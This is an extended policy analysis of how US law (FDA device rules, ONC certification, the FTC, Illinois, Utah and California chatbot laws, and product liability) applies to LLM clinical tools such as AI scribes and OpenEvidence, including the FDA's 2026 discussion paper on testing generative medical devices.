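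If the doctor had said "let's check her thyroid", the same order would only carry out the doctor's decision. The order's status therefore depends on whether the idea came from the doctor or the model, which may not be obvious from the finished note. A busy doctor could sign a note without noticing that one line of the assessment came from the model.

The FDA's only closely related example is the tool that summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis. It supports the view that documentation software can include a diagnosis without FDA review, provided a professional finalizes the text. But that tool uses findings the radiologist wrote, while an AI scribe first has to extract them from a conversation, so a mistake in the note can lead to a mistake in the diagnosis.

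The guidance also does not address AI-generated referral letters or prescription renewals, as both Covington publications pointed out. A referral letter that repeats the doctor's reasons is documentation, but adding a suspected diagnosis makes it more than that. A renewal is harder to treat as documentation because continuing a drug is a treatment decision, even when routine.

A cautious developer could limit the draft note to what the doctor and patient said and show any suggestions in a separate panel with their sources. The FDA could then judge the panel as decision support without questioning the note's status. The separation would also help the doctor see which statements she had not made.

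### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is probably the best test of how these rules apply to a successful LLM product for clinicians. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study, published in JAMA, covered 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who submitted 270 million queries.

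*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about the study, reports that 33.1% of the queries concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were outside the doctor's field. This matters for Criterion 4 because doctors may find it harder to judge the basis of an answer on an unfamiliar subject. The study did not measure whether the answers were accurate. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company.

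The company's own figures are higher but less well documented. In Business Wire's *Sutter Health Collaborates with OpenEvidence to Bring Evidence Based AI Powered Insights*, the company claimed that over 40% of US physicians used the product daily, on average. Its description in Massachusetts Medical Society's *MMS Corporate Supporter* puts the share at more than half.

OpenEvidence describes its purpose differently in its legal terms and its marketing. In its terms of use, last updated in May 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) says its services are for "educational and informational purposes only" and are "in no way intended to serve as a diagnostic service or platform" or to recommend a particular therapy. But its App Store listing, *OpenEvidence*, is subtitled "Clinical Decision Support", and the company says professionals trust the product "to make high-stakes clinical decisions". A photograph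 of its homepage in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) shows a button labeled "Construct a Workup", meaning a plan for investigating a patient's problem.

The clauses in OpenEvidence's terms that describe the product's purpose do not mention the FDA, the device definition or the four criteria, so they do not address whether the product is a device. The disclaimers are also of limited use, since the FDA can consider marketing and design as well as legal terms.

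OpenEvidence has a stronger case arguing that it meets the exclusion's criteria than denying that it recommends treatments, because the exclusion covers software that recommends them. The company says every answer cites peer-reviewed literature, and the app requires a National Provider Identifier, the number the US government assigns to health care providers. An answer that lists several options with sources a doctor can check would probably be non-device decision support. If only one option is appropriate, the single-recommendation policy could cover the answer.

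Some details weaken this argument. The phrase "high-stakes clinical decisions" could include urgent ones, which fail Criterion 4. The 2025 terms also contain advice for any "consumer who chooses to access" the information, which fits poorly with a product only for professionals. The terms allow users of some services to submit images and photographs, though they do not say that the software interprets them.

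OpenEvidence has also moved from a website into electronic health records. In March 2026 it announced what it called its first enterprise deal with a health system, Mount Sinai in New York. HLTH's *Mount Sinai and OpenEvidence Integrate AI Clinical Decision Support into Epic EHR* (2026) reported that nurses and pharmacists would have access as well as physicians. This is compatible with Criterion 3 because the FDA counts both as health professionals. In December the company offered free integration to every US health system and practice. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) listed compatibility with any electronic health record among the integration's features.

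According to *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence* in Becker's Hospital Review, the version of OpenEvidence in the patient record connects published evidence with a patient's procedures, medications, allergies and other conditions. Some of the FDA's non-device examples do the same, so this alone does not make it a device. But the maker has more to explain under Criterion 4, because a doctor needs to see which facts from the chart affected the answer. The chart may also contain hourly readings, and the software would fail Criterion 1 if it analyzed them. Cedars-Sinai plans to add its own care pathways, and it is less certain that the FDA would regard a hospital's internal protocols as accepted sources.

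### Assistants built into health records systems

Companies that sell electronic health records have their own assistants. In February 2026 Epic introduced AI Charting, which listens to visits, drafts notes and queues orders, according to *EHR Vendors Control Clinical AI* by the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra also reports Epic's claim that clinicians use its summary tool more than 16 million times a month, but that figure does not show how many clinicians use it. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot works inside Epic and other records systems. Oracle Health's Clinical Digital Assistant records the conversation, writes documentation and supports decisions in the chart, according to Sacra's *Epic and Oracle Vertical AI Threat*.

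These descriptions include no statement from Epic, Microsoft or Oracle about whether the FDA regulates their assistants, so any classification has to rely on the reported features. The summaries and notes probably need no review if they only report what the chart contains or what people said. Whether Epic's queued orders need review depends on where the orders come from, as in the thyroid example. Oracle's decision support would have to meet the four criteria or qualify for enforcement discretion to fall outside review.

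Scribes and reference tools are also merging. Sacra reports that OpenEvidence offers a phone service for calling patients that can produce a visit note with evidence added. A company that starts with one kind of product has good commercial reasons to add the other, but each new function needs its own classification.

### A hospital assistant with five functions

Suppose a company sells hospitals an LLM assistant that writes notes, answers questions from the literature, suggests possible diagnoses, warns of sepsis and drafts messages to patients. Only the sepsis warning clearly needs premarket review, but it affects how the company must manage the other functions.

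FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product", so the company has to classify the five functions separately.

| Function | Likely status | How it could interfere with the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the note | Not a device if it only records | Leaves out a symptom that the alert relies on |
| Answers a literature question | Non-device decision support if the doctor can check the sources | Uses computing power and delays the alert |
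| Suggests possible diagnoses for non-urgent cases | Non-device decision support if it gives several; enforcement discretion if only one is plausible | Puts a harmless diagnosis first while the alert warns of sepsis |
| Warns of sepsis | Device | |
| Drafts a message to a patient | Depends on who decides what it says | Covers the alert on a shared screen |

The message function is the hardest to classify. Suppose a patient asks whether she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets. If the doctor decides the patient should keep taking them and asks the assistant to explain this kindly, the assistant is only helping with the writing. If the assistant proposes the answer and the doctor reviews it, the assistant is making a recommendation to a professional, and this function must meet the criteria or qualify for enforcement discretion. The doctor would need to see the basis for the answer, which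 a message written for the patient may not contain. If the assistant sends its answer directly to the patient, it is giving her a specific treatment recommendation and is a device.

If a doctor decides what each message says, the sepsis alert is the only function that needs FDA review. Non-device functions don't become devices just because they share a product with the alert, and the FDA doesn't intend to review functions under enforcement discretion just because they do. The FDA calls both kinds "other functions".

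The FDA can still consider how the other functions affect the alert. The test under its policy is whether each function has any effect on the alert's safety or effectiveness and, if so, whether that effect could be harmful. Signs of an effect include shared data, code, memory, processors and screens. An assistant that uses one LLM for everything shares nearly all of these.

The most serious connection is probably between the note and the alert. If the alert reads the assistant's notes, a note that omits a patient's confusion could prevent a warning. The FDA gives a similar example of a product that diagnoses brain injury from electrical signals and a questionnaire. The FDA does not evaluate the questionnaire, but it expects the maker to limit inaccurate answers and show that the algorithm can detect them. The maker of the hospital assistant would likewise have to show how its alert handles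 incomplete or wrong notes.

The FDA recommends separating the device function from the others as far as possible, because this reduces risk and makes the device function easier to review. For this assistant, the company could run the alert on a separate model or a conventional program, give the alert data directly from the chart, and reserve computing power and screen space for it. If one LLM performs all five functions, the company has to explain how the functions depend on one another and has to control the resulting risks.

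The application for the alert must describe any other function that could harm the alert's performance. The company can leave out a beneficial effect unless it wants to mention it in the labeling. It still has to assess how the other functions affect the alert and document the results, even if it finds no effect, and FDA inspectors can ask to see the records.

If the FDA clears the alert, the clearance does not cover the other four functions. The agency intends to publish a statement that it assessed such functions only for possible harm to the device function and for any improvement to it that the labeling claims. A hospital that reads only "FDA-cleared" in an advertisement could easily assume that the agency had also checked the suggested diagnoses.

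The company's duties continue after clearance. If it updates the LLM to write better notes, it must assess whether the update could significantly affect the alert, and a harmful effect could require a new submission. A company that updates its model every few weeks therefore has a strong reason to keep the alert separate. If the alert misses a case of sepsis and the patient dies, the company may also have to report the death to the FDA, even if it is unsure whether the alert or the note caused the failure.

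If the company removed the alert and let hospitals buy a reviewed one elsewhere, it could sell the remaining functions without premarket review, provided they stayed within the limits in the table. But doctors could still describe a feverish, confused patient and ask the assistant for possible diagnoses. If the company advertised the assistant for emergencies like this, it would again be offering software for urgent decisions, even without the alert.

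## What still governs a tool the FDA does not review

An LLM tool that reaches the market without FDA review is still subject to consumer protection law, state law and, until December 28, 2026, some federal rules on health records software. Injured patients can also sue its maker. Nobody designed these rules to replace device regulation, and each covers only part of what device regulation covers.

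| | Testing before sale | Disclosure | Reporting of harm | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device regulation | FDA review, unless the type of device is exempt | Labeling rules | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | None |
| Health records rules, until December 28 | The developer's own risk management | 31 facts about each predictive tool | None | None |
| Federal Trade Commission | Companies need evidence for their health claims | Ban on deceptive claims | Breaches of health data only | Refunds in some cases |
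| State chatbot laws | Optional in Utah, in return for a legal defense | Some states require chatbots to identify themselves as AI | Crisis referrals in California, from July 2027 | Lawsuits over companion chatbots in California |
| Liability | No requirement, but a reason to test | Warnings about dangers | Whatever emerges in court | Yes, if the patient proves the case |

### Harm that nobody has to report

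A device maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death that a device may have caused. Neither duty applies to software that is not a device. For a tool under the single-recommendation policy, the duty may still exist in law, but the FDA does not intend to enforce it.

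Suppose an unreviewed tool recommends a drug the patient is allergic to, the doctor prescribes it and the patient dies. The hospital may investigate and complain to the vendor, but neither the hospital nor the vendor has to tell the FDA. Other hospitals may keep using the tool without hearing about the death.

Congress requires a public report every two years on the benefits and risks of the software it excluded in 2016. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) found more benefits than risks, but acknowledged that harmful events "may be underrepresented" because nobody has to report them. For administrative software, its only evidence on patient safety was a single report about a radiology system that failed to send an exam for scheduling if the user opened another exam before saving. One report in two years, for all the administrative software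 in US hospitals, suggests that the FDA hears about very few problems.

The 2024 report is an even weaker guide to LLM tools, because it covered evidence only up to July 2024 and use of tools such as OpenEvidence has grown greatly since the start of that year. The next report is due by December 13, 2026, and FDA's *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions* invited comments for it between July 14 and August 13. Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) pointed out that the agency's policy could change if the report finds significant risks. The FDA would have to identify those risks mainly from published studies, interviews and voluntary reports.

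### How the FDA could step back in

The FDA can end enforcement discretion by revising its guidance, without proving that anyone has been hurt. It says that its policies are based on its current understanding of the risks, and that it does not intend to enforce the requirements "at this time".

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) asked the FDA to make the single-recommendation policy permanent in its guidance instead of leaving it to enforcement discretion. The FDA could do this by deciding that a single recommendation meets Criterion 3, but only Congress could make the change secure.

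The FDA also has emergency powers over devices. The statute's recall provision, as published by Justia, requires the agency to act if it finds a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause serious harm or death. A tool under enforcement discretion can still legally be a device, so this power could apply to it. The FDA cannot order a recall of software that Congress excluded from the definition of a device.

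To regulate excluded software, the FDA has to bring it back within the device definition by final order. It must first find that use of the software function is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Under the U.S. Code, it then publishes a proposed order with its reasons and evidence, and allows at least 30 days for comment before issuing or withdrawing the order. In making the finding, it must consider:

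- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software did not work as intended
- how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgment
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of its information or recommendation
- who will use it, and where

The FDA appears never to have used this power in the ten years since Congress created it. The January 2026 guidance mentions it in a footnote and cites no order issued under it.

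One likely reason is that the FDA has an easier option. If it thinks an LLM tool's explanations are too poor for a doctor to review, it can say the tool fails Criterion 4 and was never excluded. It needs a final order only for software that meets all the criteria but is still dangerous. The FDA would also struggle to gather evidence for an order, since makers of excluded software do not have to report the harm that would justify one.

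The power covers patient records, data display and decision support, but not administrative or wellness software. The FDA cannot use a final order against a chatbot intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle, however poorly it performs. A wellness product that makes a disease-related claim is easier for the FDA to act against because, as the Congressional Research Service explained, such a product relies on the agency's enforcement discretion.

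The FDA might have another way to regulate wellness chatbots. Congress let it regulate any software that meets the test for class III, and software can meet that test by presenting "a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury" that the ordinary rules for lower-risk devices cannot control. A chatbot that encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves could arguably qualify. This argument is untested, and a company would reply that it makes the wellness exclusion almost meaningless.

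### Disclosure in health records software

Many hospitals use decision support that comes with their electronic health records system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for these systems, and hospitals rely on certified systems to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, a certified system that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about that tool. They cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers must also apply risk management to these tools.

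These requirements come closest to a general disclosure rule for unreviewed clinical AI, and they are about to end. ONC's December 2025 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria, along with the 31 facts known as the AI "model card". The final rule was less sweeping, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it removed 14 criteria. But ONC kept its plan to abolish the model card. The disclosure and risk management requirements both end on December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

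ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first argument is probably true but incomplete, since some public comments pointed out that the cards' actual readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. A large majority of the comments opposed the change.

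ONC's argument for leaving these tools' safety to the FDA is weaker, because Congress has told the FDA not to regulate many of them. The antidiscrimination rule applies to hospitals and doctors who use such tools, but it does not require the tools to be accurate.

The old rule covered only tools that the records company supplied, so it did not apply to a separate product such as OpenEvidence's website. It let a hospital see how a developer had tested a tool, but did not require anyone else to check the testing. Under Criterion 4, a non-device tool must still let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, but the FDA does not inspect that information before sale.

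The rule's end coincides with an effort to connect more AI to patient records. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC looks forward to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving LLMs access to outside data.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and again after every model update. It also suggests recording how often staff override a tool, citing Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorization, the process of approving treatment before paying for it. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The public learned this only because the government kept records and an advocacy group sued for them. The pilot concerned payment, not diagnosis, but a hospital could likewise count how often its staff reverse an LLM's suggestions.

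### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a product is a medical device. A company that advertises its chatbot as accurate at diagnosing disease needs sound scientific evidence for that claim. In 2015, for example, the FTC took action against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. It alleged that they lacked evidence for their claims that the apps could assess melanoma risk from photographs of moles.

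The FTC's requirement that companies have evidence for their claims partly substitutes for testing, but it covers only what a company claims. A company that makes few claims about its tool needs little evidence, even if many people rely on the tool's answers. The FTC also usually acts after the product is on sale, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim.

The FTC has more specific powers over health data. Its Health Breach Notification Rule covers many apps that hold personal health records and fall outside HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy. Companies covered by the rule must notify users and the FTC if they are hacked or share users' data without permission. GoodRx, which offers drug discounts, agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2023 after the FTC accused it of sending users' health information to advertisers without telling them. ChatGPT Health probably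 falls under the rule because it combines a user's records from several sources. The rule would require OpenAI to report a leak of blood test results, but not an error in how ChatGPT Health interpreted them.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Such orders are closer to safety oversight than most of the FTC's work, but the agency chooses whether to issue them.

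The American Hospital Association wants the FTC and FDA to work together on guidance for wellness products, because consumers may confuse the products' readings with those of medical devices. The association also finds it unclear what users or doctors should do when a wellness product suggests seeing a professional, since the notice cannot explain what is wrong.

### State laws on therapy and medical chatbots

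States license doctors and therapists, and several have extended those rules to chatbots. Laws in Illinois, Utah and California take quite different approaches.

Illinois has the strictest of these laws. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and certain other support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

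The Illinois law exempts self-help and educational material that does not claim to offer therapy. A company can therefore try to avoid the ban by calling its chatbot a wellness coach, much as it would to avoid FDA regulation.

Utah's H.B. 452, in force since May 2025, covers a generative AI chatbot if the company represents that the chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user first gains access, again after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. The company generally may not sell or share users' identifiable health information.

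Utah also offers companies a legal defense in some enforcement cases if they write, follow and file a detailed safety policy. The policy must provide for involving licensed therapists in development, testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, and letting users report harmful conversations. The testing must show that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. Of these laws, this provision comes closest to premarket review, but the company does the testing itself and seeking the defense is optional.

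Two relevant California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. A.B. 489 bars AI developers and deployers from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. It covers a product's functions as well as its advertising, so it applies to a chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor. The state's licensing boards can enforce it.

The other law, S.B. 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

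None of these laws requires a medical chatbot's answers to be correct. A chatbot could tell a Californian truthfully that it is only software, then advise him to stop taking his heart medication, without breaking A.B. 489. If he followed the advice and had a heart attack, his main remedy would be a lawsuit.

### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Suppose a doctor asks an LLM tool that the FDA has not reviewed which antibiotic to prescribe. The tool doesn't account for the patient's kidney disease and suggests too high a dose. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient needs dialysis.

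The patient's most straightforward claim is against the doctor. Malpractice law generally requires a doctor to give the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given in the circumstances. Using an unreviewed tool is not necessarily negligent, but following its advice is not a defense if a competent doctor would have checked the patient's kidney function. The hospital may also be liable as the doctor's employer, or for choosing or monitoring the tool carelessly.

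Criterion 4 makes this worse for doctors because, in court, the maker can point to the sources and warnings it supplied to meet that criterion and argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. The patient's lawyer could answer with experiments like the one by Chanda and colleagues, in which physicians gave up correct answers after reviewing an LLM's citations. If companies know that careful users make such mistakes, a warning to check the sources may not be enough.

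A claim against the maker also raises the question of whether an LLM's answer is a product. Strict product liability, which doesn't require a patient to prove carelessness, traditionally covers physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. An LLM that quotes a guideline resembles the encyclopedia, while one that calculates a dose is closer to the chart.

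In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot to proceed, but only for defects in the app's design, not for the ideas it expressed. That distinction could help a patient who argues that the antibiotic tool should have had a check for kidney function, but would be less help to one who complains that a single sentence was wrong. Patients can also sue for ordinary negligence, which avoids the question of what counts as a product but requires proof that the company was careless.

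### When FDA review protects the maker

FDA review can protect a device maker from some of these claims. Federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Supreme Court held that because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, the patient could not argue under state law that its design or labeling should have been safer. Patients can still sue a maker for breaking the FDA's own requirements.

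A company that avoids FDA review can face claims that premarket approval might have blocked. Software that is not a device has no such protection. A tool under enforcement discretion most likely has none either, because the FDA has not approved its design or imposed requirements specific to it.

In practice, FDA review protects AI device makers from lawsuits less than it may seem. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker part that had gone through 510(k) clearance, not premarket approval. Most AI devices also go through 510(k), so their makers usually lack protection too. Clearance for an LLM tool would give the company evidence that it had acted responsibly, but probably not immunity from lawsuits.

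The same rule gives states more freedom over products the FDA does not regulate. A company could argue that federal law overrides a state's safety requirements for an approved therapy device, but it could not use that argument for a chatbot it says is not a device.

### The dispute between providers and developers

In October 2026, groups representing doctors and hospitals urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Their comments were among more than 500 on the agency's August discussion paper (RAPS, *GenAI*).

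The industry's comments emphasized the drawbacks of regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported assessing a tool by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But it warned that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and it insisted that the framework exclude software that is not legally a device. It also wanted the rules to be designed around clinician oversight.

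The providers have the better argument about testing. A developer can run thousands of cases through its model before an update, while a doctor sees one answer at a time and may not know that the model has changed. But the Chamber's point about scope shows that the providers' request is limited. Even if the FDA did everything they wanted for devices, including the monitoring after sale raised in its request for comments, the maker of a non-device tool would have no new duties.

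The American Medical Association (AMA) took a broader approach in November. It gave physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities and argued that each should answer for its own part, Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In the antibiotic case, the developer would naturally answer for a model that often ignores kidney function, the hospital for failing to notice a pattern of bad doses, and the doctor for not looking at an obvious test result.

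That division is sensible, but an AMA brief does not bind courts or companies. A large hospital can write the division into a contract, with a right to see test results and a promise that the vendor will pay for harm its model causes. A doctor who downloads a free app must accept the company's terms or not use the app. A patient who asks a chatbot directly is in much the same position, and has no doctor or hospital to sue if the answer is wrong.

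## What generative tools that remain devices may have to show

A company whose LLM tool is a regulated device has to give the FDA evidence of the tool's safety and effectiveness, but the agency has no guidance on what that evidence should be for generative AI. The nearest thing is a discussion paper it published on August 18, 2026. If the FDA adopted the paper's ideas, companies would have to test some products much as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors, and keep testing them after sale. That prospect gives companies another reason to design products that fit an exclusion.

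### What the discussion paper is

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states in its introduction that it is for discussion only and is not draft or final guidance. It does not change policy or set expectations for the evidence in future applications. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

The FDA's discussion paper covers only software functions that are already devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes its basic principle, that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, so it has a commercial interest in some of the paper's ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)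 notes that the paper does not help answer many developers' first question, whether their product is a device at all.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA is considering a framework that would place each function on two axes. One measures how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- information that does not direct anyone, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
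- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis measures how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department, or telling a patient how to adjust basal (long-acting) insulin, ranks high even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient.

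How much evidence a function needs would depend on its position on the two axes, not on whether it uses an LLM. But Covington noted that the FDA does not specify how much evidence would be needed at each position, or how the positions correspond to device classes I, II and III.

### Where the paper fits the January guidances and where it does not

The FDA is fairly consistent about software for patients. In January it kept such software outside the decision support exclusion, and in the paper it suggests that the software may belong higher on the consequence axis because patients often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. It has the same concern about software that measures something, processes signals or analyzes laboratory samples, which would help explain why Criterion 1 rules out software that analyzes signals.

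The paper also covers conversations, which the January guidances do not discuss. The FDA is considering evaluating chatbots over realistic conversations, because a chatbot that starts by giving information can drift into giving instructions. Under that approach, the maker of a sleep coach could not rely on a harmless first answer if the coach regularly gave users a diagnosis by the fifth.

Other ideas in the paper would be hard to fit into the January categories. In the paper, the FDA uses a cardiovascular risk score as its example of non-directive information. But in January it listed a tool that predicts cardiovascular events among those that need the single-recommendation policy, which suggests that the tool fails Criterion 3. It is hard to see why a score that does not direct anyone would fail that criterion. A developer could reasonably use the paper to argue that risk scores meet it,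 though the FDA could reply that the paper is not guidance.

The January guidance also relies heavily on whether software gives one option or several. In the paper, by contrast, the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". A list of three drugs with exact doses for a particular patient could therefore be more directive than a general remark that one drug is the preferred choice in guidelines. Developers currently benefit from the distinction between telling a doctor that a patient matches a drug's approved use and telling the doctor to prescribe it. The paper's approach would weaken that distinction.

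The FDA similarly reasons that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive if the rest of it tells the patient what to do. This is consistent with the wellness guidance, which lets a product suggest seeing a professional but forbids adding a diagnosis or treatment advice. The FDA's point about disclaimers would matter more for a chatbot that tells a user to stop taking a drug and then recommends checking with a doctor.

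The chest pain example is the hardest to reconcile with existing policy. Since before the January guidances, the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements against questionnaires that tell patients what type of health care facility they need. Yet in the paper, the FDA ranks advice about chest pain near the top of the consequence axis. It also counts errors in either direction as harmful. Sending too few people to the hospital delays care, while sending too many causes anxiety, wastes resources and gradually teaches users to ignore the advice, so a maker could not solve the problem by having its chatbot send everyone to the emergency room.

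Crowell & Moring advised companies to reconsider whether their generative tools are outside FDA jurisdiction or under enforcement discretion, given the agency's "evolving position". This advice is sensible for tools under enforcement discretion but goes too far for tools that Congress excluded, because a discussion paper cannot change the statute. Makers of excluded tools have more reason to check whether the product still does only what it did when they classified it.

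### Testing software like a doctor

Nobody can test an LLM on every possible request, so the FDA looked to medicine for another approach. Medical schools test students' knowledge and skills, then watch them practice under supervision, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet.

The FDA's version has two stages, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. In both, the FDA would evaluate the device "as configured and intended to be deployed", not "the foundation model standing alone", according to the paper as quoted by RAPS. A company could not simply cite the underlying model's score on a medical exam.

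Benchmarking would cover up to ten elements, depending on the product's purpose and risk. The right-hand column gives examples of how a company might test a hypothetical LLM app that decides how people with type 2 diabetes should adjust their basal insulin. These examples do not come from the FDA.

| Element | What the FDA wants to examine | Possible test of the insulin app |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm | A user mentions shaking and confusion during a chat about breakfast |
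| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing too much | A parent pleads for a dose for a child |
| Handling uncertainty | Admitting doubt and deferring to clinicians | The user's readings contradict one another |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | The user has started a steroid, which can raise blood glucose |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, without settling on an answer too early | High readings that may be due to missed doses |
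| Working with numbers | Dosing, unit conversion and implausible values | A reading of 7.2, which is normal in one common unit and impossible in the other |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy and avoiding undue reliance | A user with limited reading skills has to explain the dose back |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations | The same request in twenty different wordings |
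| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents and literacy | Users read out their results in different accents |
| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing tool errors and pausing before irreversible steps | The connection to the glucose meter fails halfway through |

The company would have to set its methods and passing scores in advance. People independent of both the company and the model's developer would judge the answers, and the FDA contemplates using another LLM as a judge if it is equally independent. The agency is wary of public benchmarks because a model may have seen the questions during training, nearly every model may score too well for the test to distinguish them, or the questions may not represent real patients.

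A high score may not mean that the product works in a clinic, so the second stage tests it in more realistic use. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigor. A company could run the product on inputs from past patients, or run it alongside normal care while hiding its output from staff. It could have trained actors play patients, or ask clinicians to assess how the product handled real cases. The most demanding method is a prospective clinical study, which might be a randomized trial. The FDA does not think every device would need one, though an app that sets insulin doses seems likely to.

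When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes. If ordinary doctors often adjust insulin too slowly, an app could match the median doctor and still do much worse than the panel.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thought that benchmarking and clinical confirmation were essentially verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. Lenz found a more basic gap in the FDA's paper, which does not discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Manufacturers normally derive their passing criteria from those written requirements.

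The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to the word "competency", which it thought implied a general, human-like ability. It preferred to test the specific tasks a device is supposed to perform. Much of this dispute is about wording, since most of the ten elements can be broken into tasks. But the Chamber is right to be cautious about the comparison with doctors. A doctor who answers a question correctly will usually still do so when the question is reworded, whereas an LLM may not. Passing an exam therefore shows less about how an LLM will handle new cases than about how a doctor will, and robustness tests have to provide some of the missing evidence.

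### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it closely after sale. The maker might periodically repeat the benchmark tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

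Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a premarket study examines one version of a product in one population, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy proposed this trade to an FDA advisory committee in November 2024, and it sells the kind of testing the policy would require.

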